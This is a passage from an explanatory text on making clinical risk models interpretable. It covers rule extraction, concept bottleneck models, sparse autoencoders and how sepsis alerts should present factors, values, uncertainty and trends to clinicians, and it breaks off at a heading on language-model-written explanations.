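Zhou and colleagues tried to combine the accuracy of a neural network with the readability of an additive model. They used a network to estimate the probability of 71 standard ECG diagnoses, then gave the additive model these probabilities and the seven ordinary variables. The combined model scored 0.828, slightly above the network that predicted heart disease directly, though the margins of error overlap. The design resembles a concept bottleneck model, which predicts clinical concepts first and then uses them to predict the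 outcome. A cardiologist can read the curve for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, but cannot see why the network assigned a particular patient a high probability of having it.

For images, Rudin relies on prototype networks, which compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. The network might classify a bird by how closely its head and throat match those of a known sparrow. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) reports that such networks can be as accurate as unrestricted ones. The comparisons are part of the calculation, so they accurately show how the network reached its answer, but its measure of similarity is hard to interpret.

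### Turning a complex model into rules

A hospital that wants the accuracy of a complex model and the clarity of rules can try to extract rules from the model. The simplest method is to run the model on many patients and train a small decision tree to reproduce its answers. The usual test is the share of patients for whom the tree and the model agree.

That test is weak for alerts. The hospital in the first section had 128 alerts among 1,000 patients. A tree with the single rule "never send an alert" would agree with the model on 872 patients, or 87%, but explain none of the alerts. A hospital should therefore measure agreement separately among the patients who set off an alert.

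Rudin and colleagues cite a proof that a single decision tree can exactly reproduce any set of boosted trees. The single tree is deeper, though, and for a model like eCART it could be far too large to read.

In *From Latent Biomarkers to Clinical Rules*, Lotfian Delouee, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) train a transformer that condenses each patient's record into 16 to 128 numbers, then use a small decision tree to find rules in those numbers. A rule such as "the third number is above 0.52" means nothing to a doctor, so they use gradients and attention weights to trace each rule back to the original variables that most influence it, then train another small tree on those variables.

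On five of six datasets, the resulting rules had a higher average of sensitivity and specificity than rules taken directly from the original variables, with gains of 0.04 to 0.23. For heart disease, however, the rules scored 0.985 when expressed in the transformer's own numbers but only 0.717 after translation into readable terms.

The final rules are also new models, trained on patients' outcomes and tested separately. A hospital could use them instead of the transformer and judge them on their own accuracy. If it used the transformer to send alerts but showed doctors these rules as the reasons, the reasons would describe a different model from the one that sent the alerts.

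## Turning variables into clinical concepts

A concept is a clinical idea that sums up many variables. For example, "failing kidneys" sums up high creatinine, high urea and very little urine. Three or four lines of concepts could explain more of a prediction than three or four lines of single measurements. Software can group the variables into concepts after the prediction, build the concepts into the model, or search for concepts that the model has learned by itself.

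### Adding attributions within organ systems

The simplest step is to sort the variables by organ system and add up the attributions in each group. The surgical patient's lactate (6.0 points) and blood pressure (3.5) both concern her circulation, so the alert would list "circulation: 9.5" and "breathing: 4.5", which still add up to 14.

Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021), in *groupShapley*, prefer to treat each group as a single member of the team, as Prescience did. Two groups can join in only two orders. Circulation adds 6 points if it joins first (from 4% to 10%) and 12 if it joins after breathing (from 6% to 18%), so its value is the average, 9, and breathing gets 5. Circulation's value differs by half a point from the sum of its single-variable values because the single-variable method gives it two-thirds of the 3-point interaction among all three measurements, while the group method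 gives it half. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (2021) derives the general rule that interactions between two variables cancel out of this difference, leaving only those among three or more.

Group values also take much less computation. Jullum and colleagues calculate that sorting 50 variables into five groups reduces it by a factor of more than ten trillion.

Adding within a group can hide a conflict, however. These are the kidney attributions of two hypothetical patients, in percentage points:

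| Measurement | Patient A | Patient B |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine | +6 | +1 |
| Urea | +2 | 0 |
| Urine output | −7 | 0 |
| **Kidney total** | **+1** | **+1** |

Patient B's kidneys hardly affect the prediction. Patient A's blood tests suggest kidney failure, but her urine output suggests the opposite. Her doctor would want to know about this conflict, because somebody may have mislabelled the blood sample or mistyped the urine volume. An interface that showed "kidneys: +8, −7" instead of their sum would reveal it.

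Some variables also belong in more than one group. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 135 intensive-care variables into ten groups and puts 24 in two groups each. Lactate, for example, counts as both cardiovascular and metabolic. If an alert added the surgical patient's 6 points for lactate to both groups' totals, the list would add up to 20 points instead of 14.

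### Concept bottleneck models

An organ-system total is only a heading, because the model never calculated anything called "circulation". A concept bottleneck model does calculate its concepts. It first turns the patient's variables $x$ into scores $\hat c$ for a fixed list of named concepts, then predicts the outcome $\hat y$ from those scores alone:

$$\hat c=g(x),\qquad \hat y=f(\hat c)$$

The function $f$ is often a weighted sum, which a doctor can read like a points score. Developers can train $g$ and $f$ separately, or train them together by minimising the error in the predicted outcome plus a penalty for errors in the predicted concepts.

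Suppose such a model gives a patient with no concepts present a 4% risk of sepsis. Poor circulation multiplies the odds by 2.7, and breathing trouble multiplies them by 1.95. The model detects both in the surgical patient and estimates her risk at 18%. Her doctor learns that she was breathing fast only because she had just been for a walk, and switches "breathing trouble" off. The estimate falls to 10%, below the 15% threshold. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) describes another kind of correction, in which the user edits the raw input and the model detects the concepts again. Changing the breathing rate itself would update every concept that depends on it.

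*Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (Narain, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) used the design to identify past cases of acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe form of lung failure that hospitals often fail to record. An expert clinician labelled 1,953 patients from MIMIC-IV, a public collection of hospital records. The first concepts were scores for organ failure and earlier lung disease. The researchers then added yes-or-no concepts, such as pneumonia or heart failure, that a language model had extracted from the notes. Missed cases fell from 77 to 22, while false positives rose from 46 to 55.

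Setting three concepts to their true values fixed 18 of the 22 missed cases and 45 of the 55 false positives. When the software also adjusted the other concepts in proportion to their correlation with the corrected ones, it fixed all 77 errors. These figures overstate how well corrections would work in practice, because the researchers made them only for patients whose predictions they already knew to be wrong. A doctor wouldn't know which predictions were wrong, and might change a correct one. In the version without notes, replacing concepts with their average values fixed 26 of the 77 missed cases, while using the true values fixed 24. Some of the fixes therefore probably came from shifting borderline scores rather than from better information about the patient.

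One of the added concepts was whether the language model classified the patient as having ARDS. A doctor learns almost nothing from this as a reason for a prediction of ARDS. It also contributed to a false positive that disappeared when the researchers switched the concept off. The notes included discharge summaries, which doctors write at the end of a stay, so this version could label old records but not send alerts.

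It is also unclear how much people gain from seeing and correcting concepts. In *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026) tested 705 members of the public, who judged either whether emails were fraudulent or which of two species a sparrow belonged to. On the emails, people were right 76% of the time without help, 81% with the model's answer alone and 83% with its concepts as well. The gain from adding concepts was not statistically significant. When the model was wrong, however, concepts raised accuracy from 55% to 68%. Across both tasks, being able to correct concepts helped only when the task seemed difficult, the concepts were easy to recognise and people actually made corrections. Some clinical concepts may not be easy to recognise, since two doctors can disagree about whether a patient's circulation is poor.

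People also use corrections to explore how a model behaves. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), only about half of the experts' changes fixed an error, and the experts made fewer changes as they learned how the model behaved.

### How extra information leaks through concept scores

A concept score is usually a number between 0 and 1, and it can carry information about more than the concept. Suppose a model scores kidney failure at 0.92 in patients who also have an infection and at 0.88 in patients who do not. A doctor would read both scores as kidney failure, but the rest of the model can use the difference to detect the infection. The prediction would then seem to depend only on the kidneys when it also depends on the infection.

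Researchers call this leakage. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) distinguishes leakage between concepts, as when infection is also on the list, from leakage about the outcome itself. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures it as

$$I(y;\hat c\mid c)=H(y\mid c)-H(y\mid \hat c,c)$$

Here $c$ is the list of yes-or-no concepts, $\hat c$ is the list of scores, and $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about the outcome $y$. The result is zero if the scores add no information about the outcome beyond the yes-or-no answers.

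Leakage can be severe. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), a model that had to tell whether a handwritten digit was odd or even reached high accuracy even with concepts that carried no information about the answer. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) points out that a leaky score can no longer be read as the probability that the concept is present. Leakage also makes corrections unreliable. In the example, a doctor who sets "failing kidneys" to 0 also erases the model's evidence of infection.

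The usual remedy is to train the two parts separately and round each score to yes or no. This can reduce accuracy if the list of concepts is incomplete, so some designs let extra information bypass the concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that blocking this information can make predictions substantially worse. *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025) suggests testing a model by changing the concepts and measuring how much the prediction changes. If it barely changes, the concepts on the screen are not the main reason for the alert.

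Bottleneck models also need training records in which somebody has labelled every concept. They can require larger datasets than ordinary models, according to *TRACE* (2026), which applies the design to scans of glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour.

### Looking for concepts inside a trained model

A hospital that already has a neural network can test whether the network responds to a particular concept, such as kidney failure. The network turns each patient's record into a row of internal numbers before it makes a prediction. Developers collect records of patients with and without kidney failure and find the direction in which the two groups' internal numbers differ, called a concept activation vector. If $h$ is a patient's internal numbers, $f$ the rest of the network and $v$ the vector, then $\nabla f(h)\cdot v$ is how fast the prediction rises as $h$ moves in that direction. The method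 can test only concepts that developers have thought of and can find examples for.

A sparse autoencoder searches for concepts without examples. It is a second network that learns a dictionary of patterns and rebuilds the first network's internal numbers from a few of them at a time:

$$z=\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}h),\qquad \hat h=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b$$

$W_{\text{enc}}$ gives every dictionary entry a score, and TopK keeps the $K$ highest scores and sets the others to zero. $W_{\text{dec}}$ and the constant $b$ turn those $K$ scores into an approximation of $h$. Because only a few entries can be active at once, each one tends to specialise.

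In *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations*, Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath (2026) applied a sparse autoencoder to a small transformer that reads coded hospital records. They expanded the transformer's 384 internal numbers into 3,072 entries, of which 16 could be active at a time. At the transformer's input, nearly half of the entries responded to a single kind of token. Six layers further in, the average entry responded to about 30 kinds. One of these entries combined a high level of troponin, a sign of heart damage, with a high white-cell count and electrolyte replacement, and it was the strongest single predictor of death.

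However, only 21% of the entries reappeared when the researchers retrained the autoencoder from different random starting points. The dictionary also lost information. For predicting death from the first 48 hours of intensive care data in MIMIC-IV, its AUROC was 0.836, compared with 0.914 for the original internal numbers and 0.864 for a simple count of tokens. On another set of records, the AUROC fell by only 0.009.

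Results on medical images look better. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) kept up to 87.8% of a model's performance with only ten entries. These dictionaries tend to split broad ideas into many narrow ones. *Glyph* (2026), which finds concepts in images, reports and laboratory data, addresses this by training shorter versions of its 8,192-entry dictionary along with the full one, so the first entries have to capture the broad ideas. *ECG-InterpBench* (2026), a comparison of models that read heart tracings, warns that no single measure can establish whether such entries are interpretable.

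### The Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoder

Yeo and colleagues designed the Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoder to specify when a pattern occurred and which measurements it involved, which an ordinary dictionary entry does not do. They used 48-hour intensive-care records from MIMIC-III and its successor, MIMIC-IV, which come from the same hospital. The MIMIC-III set has 28,626 stays and 135 variables, and the MIMIC-IV set has 46,140 stays and 132 variables. They trained five kinds of neural network to predict death in hospital, a stay of more than seven days, and readmission within 30 days.

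The method leaves each trained network unchanged and arranges its internal numbers in a grid, with a cell for every variable at every hour. The dictionary has 1,280 entries. Each one rebuilds the cells of at most three variables and has four time windows, which the researchers call islands. A window centred on hour $\mu$ with width $\sigma$ gives hour $t$ the weight

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(t-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

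A window centred on hour 24 with a width of 3 hours gives hour 24 a weight of 1, hour 27 about 0.61 and hour 30 about 0.14. The entries have 5,120 windows in all, and the software keeps 128 of them for each patient. Training favours a dictionary that rebuilds the grid accurately and draws each entry's variables from one organ system.

A separate selector chooses the patterns that mattered to the prediction, because a dictionary can rebuild the grid well without showing which ones did. The selector is trained so that the chosen windows reproduce the network's prediction and the remaining ones do not. For each patient, it gives the windows weights that add up to 64. For one patient, the result was a short history of declining kidney function around hour 20, worse kidney injury around hour 33 and coma around hour 46.

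The researchers tested the method with AOPC, the average change in the prediction as the software removes the highest-ranked inputs. They replaced each removed value with the patient's measurement of the same variable that was nearest in time. The table shows the averages over all tasks and both sets of records. The TSR method rescales gradients for data measured over time. BAT has no result for attention.

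| Network | Temporal Island | Integrated gradients | TSR | Attention | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete transformer | **0.086** | 0.060 | 0.063 | 0.053 | 0.002 |
| The same, pretrained | **0.076** | 0.051 | 0.054 | 0.019 | 0.003 |
| HyMaTE | **0.097** | 0.049 | 0.062 | 0.051 | 0.002 |
| BAT | **0.043** | 0.031 | 0.037 | – | 0.006 |
| STraTS | 0.016 | 0.067 | **0.071** | 0.016 | 0.007 |

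The new method came first on four of the five networks. The exception was STraTS, which repeatedly averages each layer's output with its input. The dictionary relies on differences between variables, and this averaging blurs them. When the researchers changed this step and retested one task, the score rose from 0.015 to 0.044, close to the 0.050 for TSR.

The ranking depends heavily on how the software removes values. When it deleted measurements, the method led on two networks. When it replaced them with each variable's median, the method led on only one, by 0.001, and integrated gradients usually did better. The median test may unfairly favor integrated gradients, because Yeo and colleagues also used the median as the baseline for that technique. The results show that the method is competitive, but not that it is generally more faithful than attribution.

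The time windows don't explain the method's success either. On one network and task, the full method scored 0.149, compared with 0.145 without the windows. An ordinary sparse autoencoder with an adapted selector scored 0.155. Removing the reward for keeping to one organ system raised the full method's score to 0.184, so the reward made the concepts less faithful to the network, at least in this test. The added structure does make the entries easier to read. Without the organ-system reward, the share of entries with at least two variables from the same system fell from 91.9% to 36.9%.

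### What the labels contribute

The dictionary entries have no names, so a language model named each one based on its three main variables, its association with death and the patients in whom it was most active. Four clinicians with at least ten years' experience then rated 30 of the names from 1 (completely wrong) to 5 (accurate and clinically meaningful). Their average ratings ranged from 4.07 to 4.40, and nobody gave a 1. Low ratings often went to names that were too specific, such as "cardiogenic shock" when the variables could not show that the heart was the cause.

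The researchers also had a language model write two explanations for each of 50 patients, drawing on the same patient data for both. It wrote one from the five leading concepts and their names, and the other from 75 measurements ranked by integrated gradients. The table shows how many times each version won, first by majority vote of the four clinicians and then according to a second language model.

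| Question | Clinicians: concepts / measurements / tie | Language model: concepts / measurements / tie |
|---|---|---|
| Which reasons better in clinical concepts? | 39 / 4 / 7 | 33 / 15 / 2 |
| Which is more useful for deciding what to do? | 23 / 9 / 18 | 32 / 18 / 0 |
| Which is more faithful to its source? | 4 / 4 / 42 | 15 / 11 / 24 |

When the researchers removed the names and descriptions but kept the variables, time windows and weights, the Temporal Island version lost nearly all of its lead on clinical concepts. The language-model judge chose it 24 times and the ranked measurements 23 times, so most of the advantage had come from the names and descriptions.

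Simpler ways of presenting the measurements reduced or reversed that advantage. When the researchers grouped the ranked measurements by organ system, the Temporal Island version won by only 27 to 21. When a language model first summarised each patient's ranked measurements as concepts, the measurements won by 39 to 11. However, a hospital can check the name of a dictionary entry once and reuse it for every patient, while the wording of a language model's summary can change from patient to patient.

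### What a doctor gains from the dictionary

A reusable vocabulary with times attached is an improvement on a grid of 135 variables and 48 hours, and it stayed fairly stable under retraining. When Yeo and colleagues repeated the whole process from different starting points, 77% of the matched entries shared at least two of their three main variables. But the strength of matched entries' responses to the same patients had a correlation of only about 0.41, so two entries with similar variables could still pick out different patients.

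Even with the dictionary, a doctor who reads five concepts sees only part of the reason for a prediction when the budget is 64 windows. If the windows' contributions shrank as 1/rank, as in the earlier example, the top five would cover about 48% of the total.

A doctor also cannot change the prediction by correcting these concepts, as they could in a bottleneck model. The network does not use the dictionary to make its prediction, so crossing out "acute kidney injury" on the screen would not affect the alert. The doctor would have to correct the underlying measurements and run the network again.

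The names may be wrong in ways that are hard to see. The entry named "severe metabolic acidosis", a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, includes a type of insulin, perhaps because many of the patients had diabetes. One named for stable blood pressure gives weight to a heart-failure test that none of the patients chosen to illustrate it had received. Another, named "sustained normal temperature", has three variables but depends almost entirely on temperature.

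A hospital could test whether an entry's name fits by applying standard criteria for acute kidney injury to new patients and comparing how often the entry is active in those who meet the criteria and those who do not. The clinicians' ratings cannot replace this test, because the clinicians saw the same selected examples as the language model that chose the names.

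## What the alert should show

Clinicians can easily overlook what an alert shows on the screen. In *Clinician perspectives on how situational context and augmented intelligence design features impact perceived usefulness* (2024), twelve clinicians worked through sepsis cases in a simulated patient record that displayed a risk score. None mentioned the score in their first analysis until the interviewer asked about it.

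Every item on an alert takes time to read, so each one should let the reader check something that matters. Most evidence on which items are worth reading comes from interviews and mock-ups, which show what clinicians want more reliably than what improves their decisions.

### How many factors to list

*An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* (Jung, Zerlik and colleagues, 2026) showed four intensive-care doctors and four nurses a mock-up of software that recommends ventilator settings. Both groups preferred a chart of the seven most important variables to a scrolling chart of all the variables. The doctors suggested leaving the numbers off the axis because they cared only about the relative sizes.

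Two factors seem too few for an alert to show. Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, asked 15 German clinicians, mostly cardiologists, to compare three explanations of a prediction that a heart-failure patient would soon deteriorate. The explanations were a bar chart of SHAP values, a table of changes that would lower the risk, and a rule based on two blood tests. Twelve of the 15 ranked the bar chart first, and ten found the rule too simple. However, the model had only seven inputs, so a chart could include them all. A seven-bar chart for the second Epic model would look just as tidy but leave out 59 variables.

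Clinicians can read such charts. Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, tested the charts with 15 nurses and 15 other clinicians, using a sepsis test authorised by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Participants interpreted the SHAP values correctly in 235 of 240 readings, and all 30 preferred the display that included them. The study did not measure whether the charts affected clinicians' decisions. A doctor can also read a bar correctly without realising that part of its length comes from interactions between the model's inputs.

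Henry, Kornfield and colleagues (2022), in *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, interviewed 13 physicians and seven nurses who had used an older system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), for at least six months. TREWS is a sepsis model from Johns Hopkins University, which the FDA cleared in 2026, according to HospiMedica's *FDA-Cleared AI System Detects Sepsis Earlier and Reduces Mortality* (2026). Its alert page listed the model's measurements with their values and put a star beside the most important ones, without showing a number for how important each was. To choose these, the software replaced each value with the population average and recorded how much the predicted risk changed.

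For the surgical patient, this method gives 10 points for lactate, 8 for breathing rate and 7 for blood pressure. These add up to 25 points, more than the 14-point rise in her risk, because replacing any one measurement also removes its interactions with the others. Stars avoid this confusing total, but they don't show how much more one factor matters than another.

By default, the alert could reasonably show three factors and a line for everything else. Three is about as many interacting variables as a person can follow, and the extra line shows how much the list omits.

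### Values, normal ranges and trends

Next to a bar labelled "lactate", the alert should show the result and the time staff took the sample. This adds only a few words, and it lets the doctor compare the alert with the chart and the patient. It also gives a nurse something definite to pass on by phone.

The clinicians who spoke to Haas and colleagues asked for normal ranges and changes over time. One cardiologist said that a risk of 83% meant little on its own, but that a tenfold increase would be a reason to call the patient at once. Ten of the 14 intensive-care clinicians interviewed by Rahman and colleagues wanted trends in measurements such as breathing rate, not routine facts such as length of stay. A senior nurse pointed out that staff already know long stays bring complications.

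Alerts should show trends with real dates and times. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support*, Wu, Vera and colleagues (2026) tested a prototype for HIV care that plotted results against numbered visits. They suspect that the missing dates lowered clinicians' ratings of its explainability.

Ranges and trends can also mislead doctors about how the model works. A heart rate of 95 is within the usual range of 60 to 100, but it may still raise the estimate if the hospital average is 80. A doctor who sees "normal" beside a positive contribution could think it is a mistake. Similarly, if a model uses only the latest lactate result, a rise since yesterday is useful background, but the model did not use it. The interface should separate the information the model used from the information shown only for context.

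### Factors that lower the risk

An alert that lists only the factors that raised the predicted risk is one-sided, and this matters most to a doctor who is thinking of dismissing it. One more line, showing the strongest factor that lowered the predicted risk, would take a second or two to read.

Doctors may also give more thought to evidence that doesn't fit. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied eight kinds of AI information, including risk scores, unusual features of a case, the actions of other doctors and recommended treatments. They followed six intensive-care teams on their rounds, then gave 25 physicians in specialist training four difficult cases each, three with an AI display and one without. The physicians were deciding how to treat sepsis, not whether a patient had it, so the results apply only indirectly to alerts.

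One display listed the features that a patient shared with similar patients and those that set her apart. The shared features had no visible influence. The unusual ones included a history of heart-valve disease, although her latest heart scan showed none. This contradiction prompted four of the five physicians who saw the display to investigate further, and they decided that she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six physicians without an AI display for this patient gave her more than a litre. The study did not establish which decision was better.

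Reassuring factors need careful wording. A line such as "normal temperature lowers the risk" is true on average, but a normal temperature does not rule out sepsis, since some patients with sepsis have one.

### Missing and out-of-date data

An alert can be wrong because a result is missing, old or mistyped. Jung and colleagues put a warning about unusual input values on the first screen and a list of the available inputs on the second. The doctors chose the most detailed version of the list, which showed the value and time of every measurement, and wanted to judge for themselves whether a result was out of date. The nurses chose the shortest version, which showed only whether each input was available, and asked for a way to correct wrong values.

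When nothing was wrong, the doctors wanted to see the words "No Input Warning", while the nurses wanted an empty space. The doctors' choice is probably safer, because an empty space could also mean that the software had failed to run the check.

The software can also return no score. *The Sepsis ImmunoScore Predicts Sepsis, Mortality, and Deterioration Better than Clinical Scores* describes a model with up to 22 inputs, 12 of which are required for a valid result. Lactate is one of the ten optional inputs, so a doctor can't assume from a valid score that the model had a lactate result.

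*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a sepsis model from the University of California San Diego. It is designed to label a case "indeterminate" if the data look wrong or the patient is unlike those it was trained on. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports on the hospital system's later use of COMPOSER to alert nurses in two emergency departments. The "indeterminate" label can prevent false alarms, but staff must not read it as "low risk", because a patient may have few test results simply because nobody has examined them properly.

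### Uncertainty

Six of the clinicians who spoke to Rahman and colleagues wanted to know how certain a prediction was or whether it might be biased. Jung and colleagues showed certainty as a traffic light with a percentage and a label.

A certainty percentage shown beside a risk is easy to misread, because the risk already expresses uncertainty. If the screen showed "certainty: 80%" next to the surgical patient's 18% risk, a hurried reader might think she had an 80% chance of sepsis. Showing a range is clearer. If models trained on slightly different records put her risk between 12% and 25%, the doctor can see that some of them would not have sent an alert.

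The range of risk shown in an alert must be narrow enough to use. Haas and colleagues showed clinicians a two-test rule that put the patient's risk between 67% and 100%, and four clinicians complained that this was too wide. One said it would not help to decide which of two patients to see first.

A middling risk estimate can still be useful. Sivaraman and colleagues found that such estimates led some physicians to look for more information, for example by giving a little fluid and watching the response. An alert could also state how often alerts at that hospital turn out to be right, in a form such as "about one in four," which doctors can read quickly and understand without statistics.

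### Similar past patients

An alert might report that 18 of the 100 most similar past patients developed sepsis. Sivaraman and colleagues built displays like this. A neural network trained on intensive-care records picked out the 100 patients most like the current one, and the risk was the share of them who had the outcome. The comparison therefore accurately described the last step in the calculation. If a hospital added similar patients to an alert from a model that calculated risk differently, they would only illustrate the alert and would not be the reason for it.

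The physicians liked counts of real patients, which one physician called "true data", but they doubted whether the comparison captured everything important. One thought her patient also had kidney failure caused by liver disease and wanted the system to account for it. A doctor has to see what the patients have in common to check such a comparison, and that takes much longer than reading one number.

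Showing physicians what other doctors did strongly affected their choices. One patient was an elderly woman who risked needing a ventilator if she received too much fluid. The physicians who saw that most doctors had not given similar patients drugs to raise blood pressure all chose to give her fluid instead. Her actual doctor had given her drugs to remove fluid. Nobody knows which choice was better for her, and the most common treatment is not always the best one.

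### What would change the estimate

A statement such as "with a normal lactate, the risk would be 8%" shows a doctor how much the predicted risk depends on one result. Calculating it takes one more run of the model.

Tables of such statements are harder to use. Haas and colleagues showed 15 clinicians a table of three sets of altered blood results, each with the resulting risk. Six mistook the three rows for measurements over time, and seven found the table too slow to read. Some of the changes were also poor guides to treatment. One cardiologist worried that a colleague might order an unnecessary transfusion after seeing the risk fall with higher haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood.

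These problems are smaller if the alert contains a single sentence about a result that could be wrong. For example, "If this lactate is wrong, the risk is 8%" suggests repeating the test, whereas "Lowering lactate reduces the risk to 8%" sounds like treatment advice, which the model cannot justify.

### A suggested next step

Clinicians often want to know what to do with a prediction. Mingels and Penders (2026) compared interviews with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands in *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*. The clinicians asked how to act on the output, while the experts focused on technical details and performance measures. One of the doctors who saw the ventilator mock-up made a similar complaint, asking what consequences to draw from the chart of important variables.

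Merely naming a treatment can change what doctors consider. In one case used by Sivaraman and colleagues, every AI display mentioned diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid. Of the 19 physicians who saw a display, 12 considered giving diuretics and nine gave them. Only one of the six without a display considered them. This effect is useful if the doctor has forgotten a good option, but harmful if the option is bad.

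A model that predicts sepsis has not learned which treatment works, so the suggested step should come from the hospital's own guidelines and be labeled as coming from them. It should usually be a check. A senior doctor interviewed by Rahman and colleagues had a similar view, trusting such a tool to list the patients to see first but not to choose drugs or doses.

### What appears at once and what waits for a click

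Showing everything would make the alert too long, so many designers put the details on a second screen. Eight of the clinicians in the heart-failure study wanted a combination of explanations, and one suggested showing the bar chart first with the table of changes a click away. The ventilator mock-up also had two levels, and the doctors found the second useful, but the nurses found it too detailed.

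Many doctors will never open a second screen. *Effectiveness and usage of a decision support system to improve stroke prevention* (2017) reports a trial in which family doctors saw 3,848 notifications and clicked on 188 of them (5%) to read the advice. Clicks declined over the following months. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* (2019) reports a higher rate, but for opening the alert itself rather than extra detail about it: doctors opened 627 of the 799 medication alerts addressed to them (78%). The TREWS users had little time to explore which variables mattered.

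A warning that a key result is missing or four hours old belongs on the first screen. The full list of variables, the similar patients and the model's test results can appear after a click.

The timing of an alert also matters. Several physicians in Sivaraman and colleagues' study wanted to form their own impression before seeing unusual features. TREWS waited for a sign of organ damage before it sent an alert, so that staff had something to verify. Henry and colleagues think this helped people trust it, but waiting gives up some of the early warning the model is meant to provide.

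### Three versions of one alert

The simplest alert for the surgical patient gives only the score:

> Sepsis risk 18% (alert threshold 15%)

It takes a second or two to read. Her doctor learns that the risk is only just above the threshold, but has to search the chart to find out why.

The second version adds a bar chart of her Shapley values:

| Rise from the hospital average of 4% | Percentage points |
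|---|---|
| Lactate | ██████ 6.0 |
| Breathing rate | ████▌ 4.5 |
| Blood pressure | ███▌ 3.5 |

Now the doctor knows which three measurements to look up. The chart doesn't include their values or times, and it hides the interactions.

The third version replaces the bars with a short text:

> Her sepsis risk was 4% at midnight, 7% at 03:00 and 18% at 06:00, above the alert threshold of 15%. Her lactate rose from 1.4 mmol/L at 18:00 to 3.1 at 02:10 (normal is below 2.0). Between midnight and 05:50, her breathing rate rose from 16 to 24 a minute (normal is 12–20) and her systolic pressure fell from 122 to 98 (her usual is 125). The lactate result is nearly four hours old and is worth repeating at the bedside. With an ordinary result, the risk estimate would be 8%, below the threshold but twice the hospital average.

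The doctor can see that the lactate measurement is old and the other two are recent. A normal value for any of the three would cancel the alert, but lactate is the best one to repeat because of its age and because it has the largest effect. A normal result would not explain why her blood pressure is falling, so the doctor should still examine her for bleeding.

| Version | What it adds | What it lacks |
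|---|---|---|
| Score | The size of the risk | Any way to check it |
| Bar chart | Where to look, and each measurement's share of the rise | Values, times and interactions |
| Short text | Values, times, trends and one test worth repeating | Each measurement's share of the rise |

The text also mixes the latest measurements, which are the only ones this model uses, with earlier ones included as context. A final design could print the earlier ones in grey.

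The third version is about 80 words long and takes roughly 20 seconds to read. Reading the 128 alerts in the first section's example would take 43 minutes, including 32 minutes on false alerts. If every alert also led to a five-minute repeat test at the bedside, staff would spend eight hours testing patients who did not have sepsis. It makes sense to suggest a bedside check only when the result could change what the doctor does.

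### When clinicians want different things

No single layout will suit everyone. Two of the 14 clinicians interviewed by Rahman and colleagues thought that junior staff need explanations more, because they are still learning, while senior staff mainly want to know why the software disagrees with them. This evidence is thin, because one of the two was a senior nurse speaking about junior colleagues, and only three of the 14 had less than ten years' experience.

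The difference between doctors and nurses in the ventilator study is also uncertain. The four doctors had helped develop the system and the four nurses had never seen it, so familiarity may explain part of the difference. An optional second screen is still a sensible compromise, provided inexperienced staff do not need it to spot a bad alert.

Doctors may also need reasons less the longer they use a tool. Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations help people start trusting a tool, and that its track record matters more later. But none of their participants had used AI-based decision support at work, so this conclusion was mostly a forecast.

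The TREWS interviews are better evidence because the users had months of experience. They didn't think knowing the model's logic for a particular patient would change their decisions. They had come to trust TREWS by watching it work, hearing colleagues recommend it and learning how researchers had tested it. Some still wrongly believed that it only checked whether measurements had crossed fixed limits. But they all worked at one hospital where staff had readily adopted the system, and people who distrust a model may keep wanting reasons for longer. Trust based on experience can also become outdated if the hospital's patients change or the developer updates the model.

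The most serious conflict is between giving clinicians explanations they like and giving them explanations that are faithful to the model. Twelve of the 14 intensive-care clinicians said they trust a tool more when it agrees with their own thinking. In the heart-failure study, ten of the 15 said the bar chart matched their clinical experience. One cardiologist was pleased that the top factor was the one they would have guessed.

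Agreement of this kind shows that an explanation is plausible, but the explanation may still not be faithful to the model. If the surgical patient's alert had come mainly from the night-time test order, clinicians would probably still have preferred a chart that listed raised lactate first. The unanimous preference found by Watson and colleagues has the same limit. They compared a display with SHAP values to one without them, so the result cannot show whether clinicians would have liked a chart of false values just as much. Clinicians are the right people to judge whether an alert is clear and quick to read, but the hospital's data staff have to test separately whether the factors it lists are the ones that led to the model's prediction.

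## Reasons written by language models

Software could produce the short text in the third version of the surgical patient's alert by filling numbers into a fixed template. Many researchers now use a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, to write such text instead. Some have a separate model predict the risk and SHAP divide it among the variables, then use the language model only to turn the resulting table into sentences. Others give the language model the patient's record and ask it for both a prediction and the reasons.

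A doctor could not tell from the finished paragraph whether the language model had made the prediction itself or only put a table it was given into words. A hospital can check the model's sentences against the table if there was one. When the model makes the prediction itself, there is no table to check, so the hospital has to run experiments to find out whether the stated reasons influenced the prediction.

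### Putting attributions into words

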